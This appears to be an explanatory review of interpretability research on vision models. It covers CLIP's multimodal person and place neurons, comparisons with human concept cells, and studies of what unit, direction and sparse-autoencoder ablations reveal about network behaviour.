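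The unit also responds to real spiders and spider-themed icons, so "spider-related things" would describe much of its behaviour as well as "Spider-Man" does. However, it also responds to Peter Parker, the hero's everyday identity, and to other heroes and villains from the films and comics, who have little to do with spiders except through the story.

Other units respond to Jesus Christ, Hitler and Lady Gaga. Which people have a unit varies between versions of CLIP, and seems to depend on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly others react to them. Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every version they examined.

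They tested the Trump neuron over its whole range with about 650 hand-labelled images, much as Cammarata had done for a curve detector. Activations are in standard deviations from zero:

| Activation | Images |
|---|---|
| Above 30 | more than 90% related to Trump |
| Positive but weaker | includes associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon |
| About −3 to −6 | images found by searching for "black rights" and "gay rights" |

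The negative values come from before the ReLU. They show what counts as evidence against Trump under the unit's incoming weights, but later layers can't use them because the ReLU sets them to zero.

In a second test, the researchers collected photographs of eleven people speaking at a microphone and measured the unit's median activation for each person. Their chart runs from Nelson Mandela and Martin Luther King through Jeff Bezos, Steve Jobs, Hitler, Obama, Ted Cruz and Hillary Clinton to Bannon, Pence and Trump. Clinton, Trump's opponent in 2016, is closer to him in this order than Cruz, a senator from his own party. The unit's activation therefore seems to depend on how closely people associate someone with Trump, not on whether the two agree.

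### People, places and feelings without their own unit

CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it can recognise. Goh and colleagues say that it represents them with combinations of units, often ones with related meanings. The Trump neuron, for example, helps to represent Pence. Goh and colleagues found no exact counterpart to the human brain cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston, but they did find a unit for *Friends*, the television series in which she starred, that responds to her.

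Places show a similar pattern. By a conservative estimate, about 4% of the units in RN50x4 respond mainly to a geographical region. Every version of CLIP had a unit for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to cover it with a unit for Europe. This fits the mixed evidence on whether separately trained networks learn the same units.

A broad unit can also fail to respond to things its label covers. The Europe unit responds to the names of European cities, but the general United States unit usually doesn't respond to the names of American cities, which activate narrower units such as one for the West Coast. Anyone using the United States unit alone to find American scenes would miss many of them. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem when a specialised latent activates in place of a general one.

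In its announcement of the research, OpenAI says that CLIP can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. The researchers found no San Francisco unit, and the city didn't seem to break down neatly into a combination of meaningful units, such as ones for "California" and "city". They suspect that a direction or some more complicated structure encodes it.

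Goh and colleagues tested how well small combinations of units can identify ImageNet categories by training a linear classifier that used an average of three units per category. The correct category was among its top five choices for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Many of the chosen units covered a family of categories, such as birds, dogs or string instruments. Three units per category therefore capture much of the layer's information about categories, but far from all of it. A linear probe without this restriction ranked the correct category first for 74.2% of images, which is a stricter test than placing it in the top five.

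Emotions provide a different kind of combination, because CLIP supplies the weights itself. If the attention step is simplified, the match between an image and a text is proportional to

xᵀWu

where x lists the activations of the image units, u is the text's embedding, and W is a matrix of weights learned in training. For a text such as "I am feeling jealous", Wu is therefore a list with one weight per image unit. It works like a concept vector, but no researcher had to train it on labelled examples.

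Goh and colleagues used sparse logistic regression to find the units that best distinguished each emotion from the others, then removed units that responded to pairs of letters or words. The resulting formula for "jealous" was success plus grumpy, for "bored" it was relaxed plus grumpy, and for "intimate" it was soft smile plus heart minus sick. To check these results, they increased the activation of the top unit for each emotion on a blank image and confirmed that the image matched the emotion word more closely.

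This is better evidence for combinations than an ordinary probe gives, because the weights are part of how CLIP compares images with text. The short sums are less certain, because the regression favoured small sets of units, the researchers tidied the results by hand, and the check covered only the top unit in each sum.

### How much one person neuron encodes

Whether the Trump neuron is sufficient depends on how many pictures of Trump it misses, and the 650 labelled images can't show this. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 pictures of Trump, and the neuron's activation exceeds 30 on 100 of them and on 10 other pictures. About 91% of the pictures above 30 would show Trump, but the neuron would miss 900 pictures of him. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show precision but not recall. The microphone photographs help estimate recall, but the researchers kept only those with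 a clear view of the face.

Bocini compared the same neuron's activations on clean images of Trump with its activations on images of other things. The two averages were 8.36 standard deviations apart, enough for almost perfect separation. A trained probe could hardly do better on these images, so the single-unit gap would be close to zero. However, all ten neurons in the thesis scored 0.999 or 1.000 on separation, so the test was too easy to show differences between them.

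Neither Goh and colleagues nor Bocini compared the neuron with a probe trained to detect Trump from the whole layer. A useful comparison would need harder images, such as Trump in a crowd or in poor light, and pictures of Pence and Bannon among the non-Trump images. It would also need many more images than the 650 labelled by hand, because by Cover's count a probe on all 2,560 units could fit any labelling of up to 2,561 images.

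Bocini's other tests suggest what such a comparison might find. He added noise to the images, shuffled parts of them or made small adversarial changes, and kept only the altered images that people could still recognise. Averaged over the two kinds of change, mild and adversarial, the smaller of the neuron's responses to the clean and altered images was only about 24% of the larger. The neuron alone is therefore unreliable for detecting Trump in altered pictures, although the rest of the layer may be too.

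The evidence is clearer that the neuron does not respond only to Trump. Images related to him produce most of its highest activations, but Pence, Bannon and political slogans also activate it. Bocini generated images to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. These produced higher activations than real photographs, but nobody who viewed them recognised Trump. The figure of more than 90% therefore applies to ordinary images, not to everything that can activate the neuron.

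A unit's main subject can also change with the strength of its response. One of the units for Africa responds most strongly to flags and country names. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images across its range of activations and found that medium activations, which are much more common than strong ones, mostly depended on the ethnicity of the people shown.

Goh and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing or changing the Trump neuron. Bocini did, by setting its activations to zero or doubling them on images of Trump. His reported score of 0.279 is rescaled, and reversing the rescaling gives an average change in the image's embedding of about 33% of its length. That is a large effect for one unit in 2,560. It shows that the final embedding depends on the neuron, but not that CLIP stops recognising Trump without it. Bocini tested only highly selective neurons, so his results don't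 show how much a typical one would change the embedding.

### The brain cells behind the comparison

Goh and colleagues compare these units with cells found earlier in the human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, in eight patients with epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes in these patients to locate the source of their seizures.

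In a first session, patients saw an average of 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed them several views of whatever had produced a response. One cell responded to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not to photographs of her with Brad Pitt or to most of the other 80 pictures. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her printed name. It also responded to her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other images of Catwoman.

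Such cells were a minority. The electrodes picked up 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells that the researchers couldn't separate. Of the 993, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same person or thing. Eight responded to both a person and that person's name.

Eight of the 51 responded to two different people or things, but six of those eight signals came from groups of cells, so different cells may have produced the two responses.

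The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch report that they found this when they tested the cell again the next day with more pictures related to Aniston. A cell that responded to Luke Skywalker also responded to Yoda. The artificial *Friends* unit may therefore resemble the Aniston cell more closely than a unit for Aniston alone would.

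Quian Quiroga and colleagues had already given a reason to expect this. A short session can cover only a tiny fraction of what a patient knows, so if each cell responded to only one thing, the researchers would rarely find out what it was. The *Scientific American* article estimates that a typical person remembers no more than 10,000 concepts. If every cell responded to exactly one of them, about 9 of the 993 signals would respond to any of the 94 pictures. In fact, 132 did. For that many to respond by chance, each cell would have to respond to about 15 concepts, or about 6 if only the 51 consistent responses count.

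These figures are probably too high. The researchers chose some pictures after asking patients about their interests, and familiar subjects produce more responses. Each signal from a group of cells was also counted as one cell. Another estimate in the article is that a concept activates at most about a million of the region's billion neurons. With 10,000 concepts, each neuron would respond to ten on average, but the article adds that the number of neurons per concept may be 10 or 100 times smaller, which would lower the average to one concept per neuron or fewer. The direct evidence from Kudrow and Yoda is therefore stronger than the calculation.

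The same problem affects the cells that don't respond. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 cells or groups of cells that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the written name of the concept pictured. It notes that any of the unresponsive ones might have responded if the right concept had been shown.

Sampling is much less of a problem in CLIP, because researchers can run millions of images through the network and find a unit's weaker responses instead of guessing at them.

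The analogy is also weak when it comes to what the neurons are used for. The patient H.M. could still recognise people after surgeons removed his hippocampus and nearby tissue. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch conclude that the Aniston cell was not needed to recognise her, and that its role was to help form new memories about her. CLIP's person neurons, by contrast, are directly on the path from the image to the output.

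### Neurons in CLIP's vision transformers

Other versions of CLIP use a vision transformer as the image encoder. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) asked what the neurons in this encoder's MLP blocks contribute to the final embedding. A neuron's direct contribution is negligible, and removing the neuron reveals little about its role because other neurons encode similar things and later layers compensate for the loss.

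They therefore measured what reaches the output through the later attention heads. For each head and image patch, this contribution is

(activation × attention) × direction

The activation is the neuron's value at that patch, and the attention is the weight the head gives the patch. The direction depends only on the network's weights, so it is the same for every image. The neuron's *second-order effect* is the sum of these products over all patches and later heads.

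A single direction approximated each neuron's effects well, even though different heads have different directions and the total could point a different way for each image. Replacing the full effects with this direction barely changed accuracy on ImageNet. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of the images.

To find out what the directions mean, the researchers approximated each one as a weighted sum of text embeddings. These are some of the words they found for three neurons:

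| Neuron | Words |
|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |

Neuron 4 has a fairly clear winter theme, but Neuron 2914 had large effects on images of both cars and boats, and a longer list of its descriptions includes pinstriped suits and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that the neurons are polysemantic. The text sums alone are weak evidence for this, because a direction with one meaning would also need several phrases if no single phrase described it exactly.

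A further test shows that the overlaps affect CLIP's answers. The researchers found concepts that shared neurons with one category, then used an image generator to add them to pictures of another. When they added concepts that shared neurons with "deer" to 100 pictures of dogs, CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 as deer. The figure was only 0.3 when the concepts came from random neurons, and 3.3 when they came from words whose embeddings pointed towards "deer". The advantage was smaller for the other four pairs of categories, where CLIP misclassified between 5.3 and 8.0 pictures in 100.

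These results support single units less than Goh and colleagues' sample, in which most units were interpretable. But the two studies examined different architectures, and Goh and colleagues judged units by what activates them, whereas the text sums describe what a unit adds to the output. Gandelsman and colleagues also used ImageNet photographs, which are poorly suited to finding person neurons. With few pictures of politicians in the collection, a Trump neuron would mostly produce its weaker responses.

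The researchers also combined neurons to outline objects, averaging the activation maps of the 200 neurons whose directions best matched the object's name. The outlines had an average IoU of 0.59 and were better than those from earlier methods that needed no training on labelled outlines. The researchers don't report how well the best single neuron would have done.

### Colours and written words

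A colour is a simpler concept than a person, and a word can name a colour or be printed in it. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, used this to search all the layers of a convolutional CLIP for multimodal neurons. They made 495,000 images, each showing a colour name printed in a different colour on a background of a third. The word "red" therefore never appears with red ink, so a neuron that responds to both must respond to each separately.

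For each neuron, one study calculated what share of its total activation on its top images came from images with a given colour as the word, the ink or the background. A neuron counted as multimodal if the same colour scored highly in all three roles. The study found such neurons in shallower layers, whereas earlier work had found multimodal neurons only in deep ones. Neurons for particular colour words became more common with depth.

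The sampling argument applies here too. The test shows that some units respond to both a word and a colour, but the images contained only eleven colour words, so a multimodal "red" neuron might also respond to many other words and objects.

When prompted for the ink colour of text on a white background, CLIP chose the colour named in the text for 81.1% of images and the ink colour for only 16.7%. Arias and colleagues suggest that CLIP's many text neurons and fewer multimodal colour neurons may explain this, but they didn't test this by changing any neurons.

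CLIP can make errors of this kind without units for concepts. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test with the invented word "zarp" printed in different colours. When "zarp" was among the possible colour labels, CLIP tended to choose it. The word has no meaning, so matching the printed letters to the label was enough to produce the error.

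Goh and colleagues had found a similar weakness, which they call a typographic attack. They printed text over photographs, covering about 7% to 8% of the pixels, and recorded how often a linear probe on CLIP's image features switched its prediction to a category they had chosen.

| Printed text | Chosen category | Success |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
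| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

These attacks are better evidence of shared meaning than the colour errors. The probe had no text labels to compare with the printed letters, and "meow" isn't in the category's name. To have this effect, the printed word must produce some of the same activations as photographs of the animal.

The researchers found three of the four texts, all except "shark", by looking for units that respond to particular text. One unit, for instance, responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. These predictions succeeded, which suggests that the probe relies on such units, but the text also activates others. To test this directly, one could hold the piggy-bank unit at its normal value while the dollar signs are in the picture and check whether the attack still works.

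## What happens when units or directions are removed

*Ablation* means removing part of a network's internal activity and measuring how the output changes. Holding CLIP's piggy-bank unit at its normal value during an attack would be a small example. IoU and probe scores can't replace ablation, because a unit that detects dogs perfectly would keep its score for "dog" even if all the weights from it to later layers were zero.

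### How to remove a unit or a direction

To ablate a unit, researchers fix its whole activation map at one value, usually zero or the unit's average, and run the rest of the network as usual. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10, possibly because many units are inactive on most images, so the average adds a faint false signal.

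To ablate a direction, they subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

where h lists the layer's activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. In the two-unit example at the start, the dog patch lies exactly along U, so removing U changes its activations from (3, 4) to (0, 0). The car patch changes from (5, 0) to (3.2, −2.4). Setting unit A to zero is the special case in which v is (1, 0).

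The car patch shows a risk of this method. No unit can output −2.4 after a ReLU, so the later layers receive an input unlike any in training. If the network's output changes, the cause could be this unusual input rather than the missing concept. Zeroing a unit that is nearly always active carries the same risk.

### Class selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues first tested how much networks depend on single units. They trained some networks on true labels and others on data with some labels shuffled, which a network could fit only by memorising. As they removed more units in random order, the networks that had memorised lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. Among 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained on true labels with varied training settings, those more robust to removal also tended to have higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.914.

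This isn't evidence against the units' axes in particular, because networks that had memorised were also more sensitive to random noise added to all units at once, and so depended more on directions of every kind.

The researchers then tested whether the units that respond to one class are the important ones. They defined a unit's *class selectivity* as

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and μ₂ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on ships and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. They removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in the network's error.

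A unit's selectivity predicted its importance poorly. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10, where the more selective units mattered less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units could be misleading, but added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features.

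### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They took an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and removed one conv5 unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

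Overall accuracy barely shows damage to a single class because it averages over all the classes. A 50-point fall in one of 365 classes lowers the average by 0.14 points. In the three layers plotted, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but removing one unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points for more than half of the units in conv5.

With 365 classes, the worst-hit one could show a large change by chance, so the researchers also removed randomly rotated axes for comparison. Removing these axes did less damage to the worst-hit classes than removing units did. This result adds to the evidence that units differ from random directions, and it doesn't depend on Broden's labels.

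The more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to hurt the class it affected most. A unit's best IoU with a concept also predicted this damage, but less strongly. Zhou and colleagues take the weaker relationship as a sign that concept units contribute to many classes.

They also trained a classifier to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most, and tested it on 512 units from two other AlexNets. The classifier was right for 38.7% of the units when it used their concept scores and 38.1% when it used their class selectivities, a difference of three units. Guessing a class at random would be right about 0.3% of the time.

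### A class's most important units

Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy for a class on training images. They then tested the network on new images after removing either the top-ranked units or all the others. The middle column below gives its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, with both weighted equally.

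| Units left working | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The four most important units for one class detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. On average across classes, removing a class's 20 most important units left its accuracy at 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

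A class therefore depends on a small group of units, about as many as Fong and Vedaldi's probes needed to outline an object. These groups must overlap, because there are 365 classes with 20 units each and the layer has only 512 units. On average, a unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes.

The other 492 units may still contain information about ski resorts, despite the fall in accuracy to 53.5%. Removing units that support "ski resort" lowers the network's score for that answer on every image, and a network that never answers "ski resort" gets exactly 50% accuracy on this test. Bau and colleagues didn't retrain the network, so a new probe on the remaining units might still recognise ski resorts well.

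They also found evidence without removing anything. When they altered images slightly to make the network misclassify them, the units whose activations changed most were important for either the original class or the false one.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation can only show what a trained network has come to depend on. To find out whether networks need selective units in the first place, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training loss:

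loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it.

| Network and dataset | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (ordinary training) | 51.57% |
| | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| | 0.12 | no detectable difference from ordinary training |
| | pushed strongly upwards | about 25% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | cut about 2.5-fold | unchanged |
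| | cut about 20-fold | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | cut 10-fold | about 1 point lower |

Encouraging class selectivity even slightly during training lowered ResNet18's accuracy significantly. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce at least as much class selectivity as these networks can use.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations, and found that these became less selective too. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of these combinations hardly changed, so those layers may have moved some of their selectivity from single units to combinations. They are also the layers where one would expect to find units for beds and ski slopes.

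### How the results fit together

Separating overall from per-class effects removes much of the disagreement. Suppose that removing one unit lowers accuracy on just one of 365 classes by 50 points, and removing another lowers accuracy on every class by half a point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.14 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so a ranking by overall damage places the specialised unit below the other, even though one class depends heavily on it.

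This explanation works less well for the smaller datasets. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a 50-point fall in accuracy on one of them would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which would be easy to notice. Duplicated units may explain more of the result there.

The results of training with a selectivity penalty are also compatible with the per-class results, because an AlexNet can depend on its waterfall unit even if different training would have produced an equally accurate network without one.

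Class selectivity also differs from how well a unit matches a concept. A unit in a CIFAR-10 network could detect fur perfectly, with an average activation of 4 on cats, dogs, deer and horses and 0 on the other six classes. Its average over the nine classes other than cats would be 1.33, so its selectivity would be only (4 − 1.33) / (4 + 1.33) = 0.5. Conversely, a unit that responds to lamps, pillows and curtains could be highly selective for bedrooms but match no single object well. A penalty on class selectivity might even favour the fur unit over units for cats alone. Leavitt and Morcos's results therefore don't show that networks can do without concept detectors.

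### When other units cover for the missing one

If two units carry the same signal for wheels and later layers need only one of them, removing just one doesn't change the output. An experimenter who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Gandelsman and colleagues ran into this problem in CLIP, where other neurons made up for the missing one.

Training can make such duplication more common. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half of AlexNet's conv5 units at each training step, the trained network was much less sensitive to losing any one of them. It was also 2 points less accurate, and far fewer of its units matched concepts.

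Removing units in groups helps when several units duplicate one another. Zhou and colleagues removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a class, then repeated this with the remaining units. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by 28 points on average and ten by more than 40, while random removals had almost no effect. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports a similar contrast in vision transformers, where removing connected groups of units cut accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random units.

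In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 could usually recover from losing a tenth of their neurons if they were retrained, except when the removed tenth had the largest weights. In that case, accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of guessing, even after 20 epochs. Recovery after retraining shows that a network can learn to replace the removed neurons, but not that it already had redundant neurons.

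### Removing a probe's direction

Ablating a concept vector has a further problem, because a probe's weights need not point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. In the earlier example with units C and D, a dog adds (1, 0) to the activations and the probe's weights are (1, −1). Removing the probe's direction stops the probe from detecting dogs, but a dog still adds (0.5, 0.5). Grass adds (3, 3), so the dog now has the same effect on later layers as a little extra grass.

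The difference between the average activations with and without dogs avoids this error if dogs and grass occur independently. But in the earlier case, where most dogs were on grass and most other patches weren't, the difference was (2.5, 1.5). Removing that direction takes away about three quarters of the activation for a patch of grass without a dog.

A concept may not have a single probe direction to remove. When a probe has far more weights than training images, many directions separate those images perfectly, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that different optimisers produced significantly different directions.

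No published study seems to have removed single units, concept vectors and sparse autoencoder latents from the same vision model and compared the results. *SwordBench* comes closest. It removes directions from the final output of DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP, then passes what is left to a small classifier. None of the directions is a single unit, but one method builds its direction by weighting each unit according to how well that unit alone detects the concept.

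The first test uses portraits from the CelebA dataset. The classifier predicts whether the person is male, and the researchers remove one of 39 other attributes, such as baldness. They measure *collateral damage*, the change in accuracy on portraits that never had the attribute. In the second test, they add a text watermark to photographs, remove the watermark's direction, and measure how much of the lost accuracy is not recovered. A perfect removal would score 0% on both.

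| Direction removed | Collateral damage, DINOv2 | Watermark loss remaining, SigLIP (two tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (support vector machine) | 0.02 points | 39%, 69% |
| Difference between averages | 15.3 points | 11%, 19% |
| Units weighted by their own detection scores | 0.62 points | 11%, 49% |
| Difference between averages of latents | 16.2 points | 24%, 56% |
| Latents weighted by their own detection scores | 0.01 points | 24%, 66% |

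These results are consistent with the dog-and-grass example. Removing the probe's direction does almost no collateral damage, but this may be partly because it leaves much of the watermark's effect in place. Removing the difference between averages eliminates more of that effect, but on the portraits it also removes information about gender, which is related to attributes such as baldness. Using latents instead of units gave no consistent advantage.

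In SigLIP, most of the directions for image noise and blur detected the corruption perfectly, but removing them recovered at most 19% of the accuracy lost to the corruption. Blur destroys detail, and subtracting a direction can't bring it back. These results come from a small classifier trained on the encoder's output, so they don't show which directions the encoder's own layers use.

### Choosing units by what they do

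Researchers have usually chosen which units to remove based on what activates them. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compared this with choosing units by their effect on the network's output. For each image, they estimated how much every unit in a ResNet-50 layer raised or lowered the network's top score. An autoencoder then grouped units that tended to contribute together, and a second autoencoder grouped the same units by their activations.

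The groups based on contributions were better targets, and removing fewer units eliminated a class. Removing 2% of a layer's units greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. Contributions also identified better targets in a vision transformer, although removal was less effective there overall.

In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied an encoder for radar images. These images contain speckle, a grainy noise that makes it harder for the model to reconstruct hidden parts of a scene. The researchers gave chosen neurons the activations they would have had on a clean image, rather than removing them.

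Correcting the 36 neurons most selective for speckle made the reconstruction slightly worse. Correcting 64 others, chosen by their estimated effect on the result, recovered 44.1% of the lost quality. Equally large corrections taken from a different scene lowered the quality, so the 64 neurons must carry information about the scene.

Morcos and colleagues left open whether their finding extends from classes to features. Here, selectivity for a feature was also a poor guide to importance. But this is not an entirely fair test of the speckle neurons, because they may signal to later layers how noisy the image is. If so, setting them to "clean" would give those layers false information.

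### Removing learned features

Suppressing a single latent often has a small effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing one of eight selected latents across the whole image in an aircraft classifier lowered the correct class's raw score by an average of only 0.098. The evidence for a class seems to be spread over several latents, as it is over several units.

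In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) increased activations instead of removing them, and found that 10% to 15% of both neurons and sparse autoencoder latents could steer CLIP's output. In a sample of a quarter of one layer's neurons and latents, the neurons gave control over about 50 of 5,000 concepts and the latents over about 550, largely because the sample contained about 12,000 latents and fewer than a thousand neurons.

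The result of removing a latent can also depend on which autoencoder found it. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP, varying only the random seed. Li paired each latent with its closest counterpart in another autoencoder, removed the two separately, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. Li counted the removals as equivalent if the difference between their effects was at most half the size of the first effect.

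Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs, so the matches are not arbitrary. But two latents with the same direction can be active on different parts of an image, and removing them then has different effects. In the setting where the smallest share passed, a researcher who repeated an ablation with a new autoencoder would usually get a different result, even though the encoder hadn't changed.
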